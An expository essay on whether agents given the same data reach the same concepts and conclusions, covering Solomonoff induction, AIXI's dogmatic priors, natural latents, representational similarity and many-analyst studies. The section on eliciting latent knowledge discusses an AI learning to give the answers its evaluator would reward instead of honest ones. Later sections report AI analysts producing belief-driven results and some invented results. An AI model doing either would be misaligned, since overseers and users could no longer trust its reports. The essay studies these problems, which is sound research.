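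The result requires both learners to receive the same information. They can encode it differently if a short program translates each code into the other, because Hutter shows that such changes alter the prior only by a constant factor. But no program can use Eva's records of warmth to calculate how much water each seed received. The invariance theorem therefore covers differences in language but not missing variables. It also applies only to predictions. If two programs print exactly the same sequence, learners with different reference languages can forever disagree about which program to prefer.

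### The size of the constant

A bound on total error does not limit when the errors occur. Hutter concedes that predictions can be arbitrary for sequences shorter than the program that translates between the languages. If that program takes 10,000 bits, roughly a page of print, the choice of language can add up to about 3,500 to the bound on total squared error. A bound that large is compatible with any predictions about the first few hundred emeralds a person sees.

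Hutter replies that nobody starts with only a few hundred emeralds. If we first give the learner everything science has recorded, the sequence is already long enough that the choice among reasonable languages makes little difference to the learner's predictions. This helps against many odd languages, but not against one with a switch in 2050 built into it, because everything recorded before 2050 fits that language as well as it fits English. The argument therefore depends on which languages count as reasonable. Neth likewise notes that long-run convergence gives no reason to expect green over grue after any finite number of emeralds.

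Mathematicians have looked for a natural reference machine and have not found one. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes an attempt by Markus Müller, who imagined moving at random from machine to machine, with a higher chance of moving to machines that are easier to imitate. Stable long-run frequencies could have served as neutral weights, but Müller proved that no such stable distribution exists. Requiring a machine to have a short translation into some standard machine doesn't solve the problem, because the standard machine must still be chosen.

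### Why computable learners may not converge

No program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity for every string, so nobody can build Solomonoff's learner. People can build approximations, for instance by searching for short programs for a limited time. Neth argues that relying on approximations undermines the convergence result, because two computable approximations may disagree forever.

Neth's argument uses a construction that Hilary Putnam published in 1963. For any computable predictor, the construction generates a sequence one bit at a time. The next bit is 1 if the predictor gives 1 a probability below 1/2, and 0 otherwise. The predictor never gives the correct bit a probability above 1/2, even though a simple procedure generates the whole sequence. Every computable predictor therefore gives probability zero to some computable sequence.

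A sequence that defeats one predictor may be easy for another. For example, a sequence of all zeros defeats a learner that treats every bit as a coin toss, but a learner that expects zeros predicts every bit correctly. When one agent excludes something another considers possible, the condition for the Blackwell–Dubins theorem fails. Neth cites a 2018 result by Nielsen and Stewart that in such cases at least one agent must assign a nonzero probability to their opinions moving towards maximal disagreement as they see the same data.

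People who build approximations could prevent this by agreeing on which sequences to exclude. But they would then give up the aim of learning every computable pattern, and would share a substantive assumption about the world before seeing any data. Neth's argument shows that practical approximations are not guaranteed to converge, not that they usually diverge.

### When agents choose what to observe

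The results on Solomonoff prediction concern a learner that watches a sequence it cannot affect. Leike and Hutter studied AIXI, a theoretical agent that uses Solomonoff's method to predict the results of its actions and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. They proved that no invariance theorem can hold for AIXI, because a bad choice of reference machine can determine its behaviour indefinitely.

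Their main example is a "dogmatic" prior, which can be built around any computable policy (a rule for what to do in each situation), however pointless. The reference machine is chosen to make one hypothesis very simple, namely that the world is normal as long as the agent follows the policy, but any departure brings zero reward forever. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the prior gives this hypothesis about 99% of the weight, departing from the policy can be worth at most about 0.01. The agent will follow the policy as long as it expects more than that from doing so.

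While the agent obeys, it gets no evidence against the threat, because the hypothesis that includes the threat and the normal one predict the same observations. The agent learns to predict the results of its own policy accurately but never learns what other actions would have led to. Two agents with different dogmatic priors could therefore follow different rules forever in the same world, even if both predict their own observations well.

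The difference in language behind this can be tiny. By Leike and Hutter's figures, a machine with this dogmatic prior needs about 7 extra bits to run programs written for the ordinary machine. Those 7 bits add at most 2.4 to the bound on total squared error for a learner that only observes, but they can determine what an acting agent does for as long as the policy yields more than negligible reward.

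Exploration is the usual remedy. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and acts for a while as if it were true. An agent that sometimes disobeys will discover that the threat was empty. But exploration is risky if some threats are real. Leike and Hutter point out that an agent that explores enough to overcome any prior must sometimes take actions it expects to be very harmful or dangerous, and some mistakes may be irreversible.

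## Theorems on translating one agent's concepts into another's

Two learners who use Solomonoff's method will come to make the same predictions, but they may always prefer different programs for making them. They might still be able to translate between their explanations, by working out the value of a latent variable in one agent's model from the value of a latent variable in the other's. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove when one agent can be sure that this is possible.

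The two agents, Alice and Bob, are Bayesians who divide what they observe into the same two parts, X₁ and X₂, and give the same probability to every combination of their values. Alice explains the observations with one latent variable and Bob with another. Alice's latent is a function of Bob's if each value of his goes with exactly one value of hers. For example, temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit are functions of each other. Whether water would freeze is a function of the temperature, but not the other way around.

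### Mediation and redundancy

A latent M mediates between the two parts if they are independent given M:

P(X₁, X₂ | M) = P(X₁ | M) × P(X₂ | M)

Wentworth and Lorell require both agents' latents to mediate, which means each agent's latent must completely explain why the parts of the data are related. A die's bias does this for its rolls. If someone doesn't know the bias, many sixes in the first hundred rolls should make them expect more sixes in the next hundred. Once they know the bias exactly, the first hundred rolls carry no information about the next hundred.

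A latent R is redundant if either part alone is enough to determine it:

R = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

For example, anyone can tell a bicycle's colour from any small patch of its frame in a photograph. But the colour need not mediate between the patches, because they may also share something else, such as the lighting.

A natural latent is both a mediator and redundant. The standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. It is redundant because any sizeable portion of the gas gives almost the same temperature, and it is a mediator because, once we know the temperature, we learn almost nothing about the molecules in one portion by observing those in a distant one.

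### When translation is guaranteed

Wentworth and Lorell's first theorem is that a mediator determines anything redundant. Their intuition is that information shared by the two parts has to pass through the mediator, so the mediator must contain it.

The exact case has a short proof. Suppose M mediates, R is redundant, and for some value of M the bicycle could still be either red or blue. Given that value, X₁ sometimes indicates red and X₂ sometimes indicates blue. Since X₁ and X₂ are independent given M, both must sometimes happen at once. But redundancy requires X₁ and X₂ always to indicate the same colour, so each value of M allows only one value of R.

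A natural latent is redundant, and Bob's latent mediates, so if Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of Bob's. For example, if Bob tracked the speed of every molecule in a gas, someone could calculate Alice's temperature from his records, but not his speeds from her temperature. If both latents are natural, each is a function of the other.

The second theorem is that Alice has this guarantee only if her latent is natural. Bob can use X₁ as his latent, because X₂ gives no further information about X₁ once X₁ is known. He could equally use X₂. Alice's latent must therefore be a function of each part alone, which is the definition of redundancy. Suppose colour explains everything that the two halves of a bicycle photograph have in common, but Alice's latent also includes whether the rear tyre is flat, which only the right half shows. If Bob uses the left half as his latent, it doesn't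 determine whether the tyre is flat.

The second theorem is strict because Alice has to allow for every latent Bob might use, even one few people would choose, such as half of a photograph to explain the whole. If she knew that he preferred simple explanations, or that his senses resembled hers, she might be able to translate many concepts that are not redundant.

The guarantee also covers only the existence of a translation, which may be a very complicated function. Wentworth and Lorell accept that the agents would still have to discover which words refer to which latents. The guarantee doesn't settle Quine's puzzle about "gavagai" either, because "rabbit" and "attached rabbit parts" are functions of each other.

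Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use natural latents to find concepts likely to survive a change of theory. Temperature fits this suggestion because it outlasted Lavoisier's caloric theory of heat. Physicists who gave up caloric still had to explain why thermometers in different parts of a room agree.

### Two batches of coin flips

Real data rarely satisfy the two conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove a version with errors. They measure errors in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. If the mediator has error ε_m and the redundant latent has error ε_r, then

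remaining uncertainty about R, given M ≤ ε_m + 2ε_r

In their example, someone flips a coin 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. Before the first flip, every bias is equally likely. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches, so ε_m is zero. The majority result is nearly redundant, because it is usually the same in both batches.

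The batches may differ if the bias is close to one half. A thousand flips locate the bias to within about 0.03. The bias has a 6% chance of being within 0.03 of one half, where the majority is nearly a toss-up and has about one bit of uncertainty. The average error should therefore be about 0.06 bits, and the exact calculation gives 0.058.

The theorem therefore guarantees that someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's majority. The actual figure is about 0.04 bits. An agent who thinks in terms of exact biases can thus translate the cruder concept "mostly heads" almost perfectly.

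### Many distributions have no natural latent

An exact natural latent exists only if some function of X₁ always equals some function of X₂, and X₁ and X₂ are independent given its value. The 2026 essay *Two Classical Answers to "What Do Two Variables Share?"* shows that a little noise can break this condition. Suppose Alice sees a random bit, 0 or 1, and Bob sees a copy of it. The bit is then an exact natural latent. Now suppose that 1% of the time a new random bit replaces Bob's copy. The two observations still share 0.955 bits of information, but all four combinations of 0 and 1 are possible. Any function of Alice's bit that always equals a function of Bob's must therefore be constant. It carries no information, so the two bits remain dependent given its value, and no exact natural latent exists.

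The essay connects this to two older definitions of what two variables have in common. In 1973 Péter Gács and János Körner asked how much information people could extract with certainty from either variable alone. In 1975 Aaron Wyner asked how little information a latent could carry and still explain all the dependence between the variables. The information the variables share always lies between these two amounts, and an exact natural latent exists only when all three are equal. If Bob's bit is wrong 10% of the time, the Gács-Körner amount is 0 bits, the shared information is 0.531 bits and Wyner's amount is 0.873 bits.

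Since exact natural latents are fragile, approximate ones matter more. A second essay, *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices*, calculates how good they can be when two observations, such as two noisy measurements of the same length, follow a joint normal distribution. It defines redundancy error as the information the second observation adds about the latent once the first is known.

| Correlation between the observations | Information they share (bits) | Redundancy error if the latent explains all of it | Smallest error if both errors are equal |
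|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| 0.9 | 1.20 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| 0.99 | 2.83 | 0.50 | 0.21 |

At a correlation of 0.5, a latent that explains everything the observations share has an error larger than the information they share, so it is hardly a common concept. As the correlation approaches 1, the shared information grows without limit, while neither error needs to exceed about a fifth of a bit. Agents whose observations overlap strongly can therefore share detailed concepts with little error, although the error disappears only if their observations are identical.

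The same calculation qualifies the example of the die. Wentworth and Lorell expect the bias to be an approximate natural latent between the first 500 rolls and the second 500. But an equally long run from Bob always doubles Alice's sample, which halves the variance of her estimate and gives her another half a bit of information about the bias. Longer runs make both agents' estimates more precise but never remove this half bit. The error does shrink for the cruder concept, the majority result, falling from 0.058 to about 0.018 bits with 10,000 flips in each batch. However, "mostly heads" does not explain everything the two batches have in common.

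Wentworth and Lorell's guarantee also requires latents that the data very nearly determine, whereas some latents, such as the bias of a die, stay partly random even given all the data. They announced a proof that an approximate latent of the stricter kind exists wherever one of the looser kind does, but withdrew it in an update to the online version of *Natural Latents* because the proof had a fatal flaw. As of July 2026, whether the claim holds was known for normal distributions but not for the general case.

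Most people's models have many latents at different levels, and *A Summary of Condensation and Its Relation to Natural Latents* describes a theory by Sam Eisenstat that covers such models. For example, points on a plane might form four clusters, with the clusters in two groups. One latent gives the centre of a group and affects every point in it, while another gives the centre of a single cluster. In the ideal case, any single point is enough to determine every latent that affects it. Real clusters satisfy this condition only roughly, since one point gives an imprecise estimate of the centre. Eisenstat proved that if two agents, Alice and Bob, have ideal models of this kind, each of Alice's latents is a function of Bob's corresponding latent and the more general ones above it. The natural latent result is the special case with only one latent.

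### Agreeing on the parts and the predictions

Alice and Bob must also divide their observations the same way, because a different division can produce a different natural latent. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* uses the example of dogs. If each part is a random set of a thousand dogs, either set gives a good estimate of what dogs are generally like, and these general properties form an approximate natural latent. If the parts are instead two photographs of one dog, the natural latent will include that dog's own colour and markings. An agent who compares populations and one who compares photographs could therefore arrive at different concepts without either making a mistake. And if one agent records only warmth and the other only moisture, like Eva and Femi with their seeds, they have no shared parts.

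The assumption that the agents make identical predictions is hard to relax, because agents whose predictions differ only slightly can have very different natural latents. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* describes a channel that carries a million random bits. Alice is almost certain that the output copies the input, and Bob is almost certain that the output is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's view a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, or about one in a quadrillion. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions is only about 50 bits in either direction, which is small compared with the million bits sent. But Alice's natural latent is the whole million-bit message, while Bob's is empty because, on his view, the output doesn't depend on the input.

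One reader pointed out in reply that a short scientific paper can rightly change how researchers think about a whole system, so a small amount of evidence should sometimes produce very different concepts. Alice and Bob are also not close in the ordinary sense, since they expect completely different results when they switch the channel on. If they watched it, a hundred matching bits would favour copying by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰ and make Bob nearly certain of it too. The example is therefore a warning about agents who have not yet seen the relevant data. The essay also describes a partial repair, constructing each latent by redrawing each part at random given the other. The two latents still contain very different amounts of information, but Alice and Bob agree to within about 100 bits on what any given value implies about the channel.

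### Recovering separate factors from observations

A well-known negative result in AI research appears to contradict these theorems. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018), by Francesco Locatello and colleagues, proves that no method can recover the separate factors behind its data, such as the size and brightness of an object in a picture, from observations alone. The method also needs inductive biases that suit the data.

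A simple case shows why. Let z₁ and z₂ be independent factors that each follow a standard normal distribution, and define

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

Then u₁ and u₂ are also independent, with the same distribution. They could produce any picture that z₁ and z₂ could, with the same probability. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) explains that a learner that separates one pair of factors must mix up the other, and that even unlimited data would not reveal which pair is real.

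This doesn't contradict Wentworth and Lorell, because each pair is a function of the other. An agent who uses z and an agent who uses u have the same information and can translate everything. But they divide it into concepts differently, so one agent's concept may be a mixture of several of the other's. Two agents could therefore pass a test of translatability and still disagree about which factors are basic.

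More varied data can show which pair is right. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (Zheng et al., 2025) proves that learners can identify hidden concepts if the data come from sufficiently diverse classes, without assuming what kind of concepts they are or how they produce the data. In the example above, suppose that in another class of pictures z₁ has variance 4 while z₂ still has variance 1. Then u₁ and u₂ have covariance (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5, so they are no longer independent. A learner who assumes that the real factors are independent in every class can therefore reject u₁ and u₂. Two agents who share that assumption and both see the other class would choose the same pair.

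### Nearly equal outputs

For one large family of neural networks, which includes current language models, researchers have proved that equal predictions imply closely related internal representations. Such a network turns an input x into a list of numbers f(x), and each possible output y has its own list g(y). The probability of y is proportional to

exp(f(x) · g(y))

Suppose two networks with lists of the same length give exactly the same probabilities. The ratio of the probabilities of any two outputs must then also be the same, so for every output y and some fixed output y₀,

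f(x) · [g(y) − g(y₀)] = f′(x) · [g′(y) − g′(y₀)]

With enough varied outputs, these equations give f(x) = A f′(x), where A is a fixed invertible matrix, so the two networks differ internally only by a change of coordinates.

Separately trained networks never give exactly the same probabilities, and Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that nearly equal probabilities do not guarantee similar representations. They start from a network whose inputs form clusters, one for each output, and build a second network with the clusters rearranged. One network might place cats next to dogs, while the other places them next to lorries. They then lengthen every g(y), so that both networks classify a cat as a cat with near certainty and differ only in the tiny probabilities they give to the wrong answers. The divergence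 between their predictions shrinks towards zero, but no matrix comes close to turning one arrangement into the other. Nielsen and colleagues also found networks with similar accuracy but dissimilar representations among those they trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs.

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, tested how much this matters when engineers train a "student" network to imitate a "teacher". In one experiment with artificial data, students trained in the usual way to match the teacher's probabilities also matched its accuracy of 0.999, but their representations had a similarity of only 0.58 to the teacher's, where 1 means that a matrix can turn one into the other. On artificial images of birds, the students named the species slightly better than the teacher, but linear classifiers using the students' representations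 identified features such as crest colour barely better than chance.

The remedy was to match logits, the scores f(x) · g(y) that the network converts into probabilities. Small differences in logits guarantee similar representations, and matching logits raised the similarity to 0.999 in the artificial-data experiment. Logits preserve the ratios between very small probabilities, which barely affect the usual measure. Even if every output has a probability of at least 0.001, the bound for that measure allows the squared difference in logits to be about 190,000 times the divergence. Two agents who agree about what will probably happen may therefore need to compare the probabilities they give to very unlikely outcomes before concluding that their representations are similar.

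These results concern translation by a matrix, while Wentworth and Lorell allow any function. A more complicated translation may exist where no matrix works, but it would be harder to find. The theorems also cover only the last step of a network, so how similar whole networks are in practice has to be measured.

### Questions that the questioner cannot check

Even when one agent's model contains the answer to another agent's question, the second agent still has to extract it. A comment on *Natural Latents* notes that people often care about things that ordinary sensors fall far short of determining. Researchers call the problem of training an AI to report what it believes about such things "eliciting latent knowledge". Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that rewarding correct answers cannot guarantee a solution.

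One of their examples is an AI that answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. The developers can check its answers about temperature, but they have no record of sunshine, so no reward can depend directly on whether the sun shone. They want honest answers, meaning the ones the AI itself considers most probable. Honest answers can be false, just as a football referee who trusts linesmen who are right 99% of the time will sometimes honestly make a wrong call. Friedl and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, honest answers and true answers coincide for an AI that is capable enough and has enough information, so rewarding true answers seems a promising way to train honesty.

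An AI could learn to give whatever answer its evaluator would judge correct. If the evaluator makes predictable mistakes during training, an honest AI loses reward on those questions, and every sufficiently capable AI will imitate the evaluator instead. The main theorem covers the more hopeful case, in which the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere. For example, an engineer who labels programs as correct or faulty might get every training example right but would miss certain subtle faults in other programs. An AI that reports whether a program is correct then earns the same reward on every training example as an AI that predicts what the engineer would say, just as "green" and "grue" fit the same observed emeralds. A training method that does not distinguish between equally successful AIs may produce either one.

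The theorem does not show that training will usually produce the imitator, or that honest AI is impossible. A training method with an inductive bias towards honesty would avoid the theorem's conclusion, and one that inspects the AI's internal workings as well as its answers might too. Developers could also look for evaluators who make no mistakes in any situation the AI will face, though this is least realistic for the questions people most need help with.

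Friedl and colleagues assume that the AI and its developers use the same variables, and that each question refers clearly to one of them. The problem they describe therefore arises even between agents who share a conceptual framework. A natural latent would ensure that the AI's model contains enough to answer the developers' question, but it would not give the AI a reason to answer honestly. If the AI has no variable that corresponds to "sunshine", and none from which anyone could calculate it, it is unclear what an honest answer would be.

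## Experiments that give people and AI analysts the same data

Real people and AI systems do not satisfy the assumptions of these theorems, so only experiments can show how they treat shared data. Psychologists have given the same facts to people who think about plants and animals differently. Social scientists have given the same dataset to many teams of researchers, and in 2026 several groups repeated this with AI systems in place of the researchers.

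### People with different categories

People often extend what they learn about one kind of thing to other kinds. Someone who hears that mice have a certain organ may expect rats to have it too. Psychologists call this category-based induction, and they study it by asking people which evidence best supports a general claim. Suppose sparrows and cats share one unfamiliar property, and sparrows and blue jays share another. American students usually think the first property is more likely to belong to all animals, because sparrows are less similar to cats than to blue jays.

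People who know a lot about the animals often reason differently. *Knowledge and Category-Based Induction*, a 2005 chapter by Coley, Shafto and colleagues, describes an experiment published in 1997. In it, López and colleagues compared University of Michigan students with Itza' Maya in the lowlands of Guatemala, who depend on the local plants and animals for their living. Participants heard about two pairs of local mammals, each pair with its own new disease, and said which disease was more likely to affect all the mammals in the area. The students chose the disease of the less similar pair 96% of the time, compared with 38% for the Itza'.

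López and colleagues measured similarity by how people in each place had sorted the animals, so the Itza' answers did not simply reflect a different idea of which animals are alike. The Itza' tended to reason about ecology. Some said that two very different animals were unlikely to catch the same disease, or that two similar animals lived in different habitats and would therefore spread a disease widely. In a later experiment, Itza' Maya, American bird experts and American students sorted birds in broadly similar ways but differed more in the inferences they drew.

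The difference might come from culture or from experience. In *Expertise and category-based induction*, Proffitt, Coley and Medin (2000) tested three groups of American tree experts: landscapers, taxonomists and park maintenance workers. These experts did not choose the disease of the more diverse pair significantly more often than chance, and 56% of their explanations mentioned causes or ecology, such as where a tree grows or how well it resists disease. Expertise alone can therefore produce a pattern like that of the Itza', although culture may still matter.

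Expertise does not change every inference. In another experiment that Coley and colleagues describe, commercial fishermen and students learned that two sea creatures shared either "a property called theta" or "a disease called theta", and said which other creatures would have it. Both groups expected similar creatures to share an unexplained property. For the disease, the students still relied mainly on similarity, while the fishermen also expected the infected creatures' predators to have it. The fishermen did not expect it any more than usual in the infected creatures' prey, so they seem to have thought that predators catch the disease from the animals they eat.

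Experts may also reason like novices when they have little time. Musicians and composers who had to answer quickly rated arguments about composers by how similar the composers were in general, as novices did with or without time pressure. Another group of experts, who had plenty of time, did not rely on general similarity. One of them explained that Mozart and the rock musician Jon Bon Jovi are alike because both use strong beats. Each group had only about a dozen people, but the result suggests that experts keep the ordinary categories and add others that take longer to use.

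These disagreements are about things that can be observed. Anyone could settle the question about fish by catching some predators and testing them. The experiments do not show whether the students would then have adopted the fishermen's view, because the diseases were invented and nobody received further evidence.

### Hidden differences in everyday concepts

People from the same country who speak the same language can also have different concepts without noticing. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti and colleagues (2023) asked people to rate how similar animals were to each other and to judge which features each one had. They asked the same questions about politicians. Participants repeated some of the ratings, because people who share a concept may still answer inconsistently. If someone's second answers differ from their first as much as from another person's answers, there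 is no reason to think the two people have different concepts.

Marti and colleagues then used a statistical method that sorts people into groups with similar answers and adds a group only if the improved fit justifies the extra complexity. They estimated that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty distinguishable meanings in the population. Participants also tended to overestimate how many other people gave a word the same meaning they did.

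*A Mixture Approach to Vagueness and Ambiguity* describes a similar result for eight everyday categories. Some participants were more willing than others to count a borderline case as a member. For most of the categories, though, participants also fell into subgroups that used different criteria for membership. These criteria differed subtly and were strongly correlated. For example, two people might agree about everything that happens in a game of chess and still disagree about whether it is a sport. More facts about chess would not settle their disagreement, but each could easily learn what the other means by "sport".

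### When opposite conclusions are both rational

The same fact can make one Bayesian more confident of a claim and another less confident if the fact also depends on something else about which they disagree, as Ann and Ben disagreed about a commentator's reliability. In a 2014 paper, "Belief Polarization Is Not Always Irrational", Alan Jern, Kai-min Chang and Charles Kemp worked out when it is unfair to accuse one of two people who diverge in this way of bias.

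The two ways of thinking about disease provide an example. Suppose an area has four species of mammal in two families, and each family has one species in the forest and one on the plain. A new disease affects either all four species or only two. Gita thinks that if it affects only two, they will be in the same family, and Hugo thinks they will share a habitat. Each starts with a probability of 1/2 that all four species are affected. The first two sick species found are in the same family.

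If all four species are affected, this will happen one time in three. On Gita's view, a limited disease would always produce such a pair, so her probability that all four species are affected falls:

(1/2 × 1/3) / (1/2 × 1/3 + 1/2 × 1) = 1/4

Hugo thinks a limited disease could never affect both of these species, because they live in different habitats, so his probability that the disease affects all four species rises to 1. Unlike Ann and Ben's disagreement, his disagreement with Gita need not last. If a third species falls ill, Gita will also conclude that the disease affects all four.

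Jern, Chang and Kemp used this kind of analysis to reinterpret several earlier experiments on polarization. In their own experiment, people tended to change their beliefs in the directions the theory predicted. This means that an experimenter who wants to show bias must first find out what the participants believe about how the evidence arose. The result doesn't show that polarization is usually rational.

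### Many research teams, one dataset

In a many-analyst study, independent researchers test the same hypothesis on the same data. In the best-known example, published in 2018, Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues asked 29 teams whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned players. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) reports that 20 teams found statistically significant evidence of bias and 9 did not. A result is usually called statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5% of the time.

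The 20-to-9 count exaggerates the disagreement in one way, because two teams with almost the same estimate can fall on opposite sides of the 5% significance threshold. But the estimates also differed widely, with odds ratios from 0.89 to 2.93 (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026, *ForkSCOPE*). The lowest ratio means that a dark-skinned player's odds of a red card are 11% lower than a light-skinned player's, and the highest means that they are nearly three times as high.

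In a larger 2022 study by Nate Breznau and colleagues, 73 teams used international survey data to test whether immigration reduces public support for the welfare state. The teams disagreed even on the direction of the effect. No two teams made the same main decisions or reported the same set of numbers. Breznau and colleagues recorded the decisions they could identify, but Balaji and colleagues note that 95.2% of the variation in results remained unexplained.

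Finance researchers found the same problem in market data. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) describes a 2024 study by Albert Menkveld and colleagues, in which 164 teams used the same data to test six hypotheses about how well a market works. A standard error estimates how much a result would vary if researchers repeated one analysis on new data. Menkveld and colleagues measured how much the result varied between teams, and called this the nonstandard error. The two errors were about the same size, so a reader who looks only at the published standard error may miss much of the uncertainty.

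### Do prior beliefs explain the spread?

Studies disagree about whether analysts tend to find what they already believe. According to Bertran and colleagues, neither Silberzahn's nor Breznau's group found a strong association between analysts' prior beliefs and what they reported. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, came to a different conclusion from the immigration data. The researchers analysing the data had said, before seeing any results, whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. Borjas and Breznau classed 31 of the 71 teams as pro-immigration, 9 as anti-immigration and the rest as moderate.

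The average estimated effect of immigration on support for social programmes was 0.014 for the pro-immigration teams, −0.008 for the moderates and −0.019 for the anti-immigration teams. The gap between the pro- and anti-immigration teams was 0.033. After Borjas and Breznau adjusted for the teams' academic disciplines, experience and size, it grew to 0.085, with a standard error of 0.031.

They argue that the 2022 analysis missed the effect because it compared teams while holding their methods constant. Suppose pro-immigration teams tend to count immigrants who arrive each year, anti-immigration teams tend to count all immigrants living in a country, and the two measures give opposite results. Political views would then make no difference among teams that use the same measure, but they would still affect what each team reports by influencing which measure it uses.

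Borjas and Breznau found that combinations of five decisions accounted for 68% of the adjusted gap. One was whether to count arrivals or residents. The others were whether to combine several survey questions into one score, use a model with separate levels for countries and years, include every country, and include the 2016 survey. Other participants, who saw descriptions of the methods but not the results, rated the moderate teams' methods higher than those of teams at either extreme.

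In *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, Auspurg and Brüderl (2026) reproduced these numbers but rejected the conclusion. They say that a coding error effectively excluded 80 data points from four teams whose results went against the hypothesis, and that the association is no longer significant after they correct the error. The blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research* explains that the adjustment for discipline compares teams only with others in the same category. Each of the four teams was alone in its category, so their results had no effect on the estimated influence of political views.

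Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, replied that the claim of a coding error is false and that the criticism gives them no reason to change their conclusions. Both sides also ran many versions of the analysis. Borjas and Breznau found a significant effect, at a looser threshold of 10%, in 88.2% of 883 models. Auspurg and Brüderl found no significant effect in 81 of 84 models. These counts cannot settle the dispute, because each side chose which models to include, and models that share a questionable step are likely to reach the same result because of it.

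The argument about holding methods constant is sound, but the evidence that political views affected these results is weak. Only nine teams were anti-immigration, and the gap depends heavily on how one adjusts for discipline. It is also unclear which result a supporter of immigration should want. A reader of the blog post points out that some libertarians favour immigration partly because they hope it will reduce support for welfare programmes.

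### AI analysts with and without assigned beliefs

Experimenters can assign beliefs to AI analysts at random and record every step of their work, neither of which is practical with established researchers. AI analysts also disagree when they haven't been given different beliefs. Cui and Alexander (2026), in *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, gave six language models the routine task of finding how often government departments in the Canadian province of New Brunswick reappoint people. They ran each combination of model, instructions and settings ten times, for a total of 480 attempts.

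Results varied even between runs with identical settings, including when the model's choice of words was set to be as predictable as possible. Most of the variation came from preparing the data, where the instructions did not specify how to sort records or treat missing names. In most runs, the number of appointments had no significant relation to the reappointment rate, but a few runs would have led to the opposite conclusion. Some disagreement between analysts therefore need not come from differences in their beliefs or concepts.

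Bertran and colleagues tested what happens when analysts have different attitudes. They had four language models analyze three datasets: the football data, a trial of whether AI assistance affects how long programmers take, and surveys of American voters. They told every analyst exactly which quantity to estimate, so that analysts could not disagree just because they were measuring different things. Each analyst also received one of five personas, instructions about what attitude to take. Some personas described the hypothesis as plausible or implausible, one was neutral, and two told the analyst to look for supporting results, in one case by openly searching for a significant result.

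Another AI system checked the 4,946 runs for faults such as invented results and passed 3,303. It rejected more than half of the runs with instructions to look for support, compared with about a fifth of the others. The sceptical persona and the one that encouraged an open search for significance differed by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset, in the share of analysts who said the data supported the hypothesis. Excluding the rejected runs narrowed this gap but did not close it. Most of the difference came from the instruction to search. Personas that differed only in whether they found the hypothesis plausible had modestly different results.

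Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, found that a stated belief can be enough to lead analysts to different conclusions from the same data. Their analysts, all copies of the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.6, studied questions about immigration and welfare, coffee and health, social media and teenagers' mental health, and gut bacteria and body weight. For each question, 20 analysts received a paragraph stating one belief and 20 received a paragraph stating the opposite. All were told to analyse the data rigorously, and none were told to reach a particular result.

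On all four questions, analysts with opposing beliefs reached systematically different results. For immigration, the average gap between the two sides was 0.020, compared with 0.028 among 42 human teams, and Miao and colleagues conclude that the AI analysts reproduced 72% of the human ideological gap. But they grouped the human teams by how strongly they believed that immigration reduces support for welfare, not by their views on immigration policy, so the comparison cannot settle Borjas and Breznau's dispute with their critics. The AI gap probably also depends on how strongly the assigned paragraph states the belief, so it may be close to the human gap partly by coincidence.

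Miao and colleagues also shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years, which removed any real connection with attitudes to welfare. Analysts with opposing beliefs still differed by 0.008 on average, or 40% of the original gap. This is stronger evidence of bias than the original gap, because the correct answer for the shuffled data is no effect.

It isn't clear why belief mattered more here than in the experiment by Bertran and colleagues. One possible reason is that Miao and colleagues required every analyst to fit 100 models before choosing one to report, which gave even a mild preference many chances to influence the result. Fixing the quantity in advance does not explain the difference, since Miao and colleagues found similar gaps when they fixed it.

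### How a belief becomes a result

Miao and colleagues recorded all 100 models that each analyst fitted, in ten rounds of ten. In the first round, analysts with opposing beliefs got almost the same results. The gap between their results grew from round to round as they explored different kinds of model, and grew again when each analyst chose which model to report. Exploration and selection both contributed substantially to the gap on all four questions.

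Exploration can go wrong without any obvious mistake. In one pair, both analysts found that countries with more immigrants had slightly less support for welfare. The analyst with anti-immigration beliefs recorded this as consistent evidence of a negative effect. The one with pro-immigration beliefs suspected that other differences between the countries were responsible, and decided to look at changes within each country. That suspicion was reasonable, but the other analyst had just as much reason for it. Each analyst was quicker to question a result it did not expect, which fits Takahashi's point that people stop considering alternatives at different moments.

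The method that the second analyst turned to made a positive result less likely across all the analyses, so it was not simply picking a method known to favour its side. The choice of immigration measure mattered more. Counting immigrant residents strongly favoured negative results, and counting arrivals favoured positive ones. The odds that a pro-immigration analyst would use arrivals were 2.2 times those for an anti-immigration analyst. Borjas and Breznau identified the same choice among human teams.

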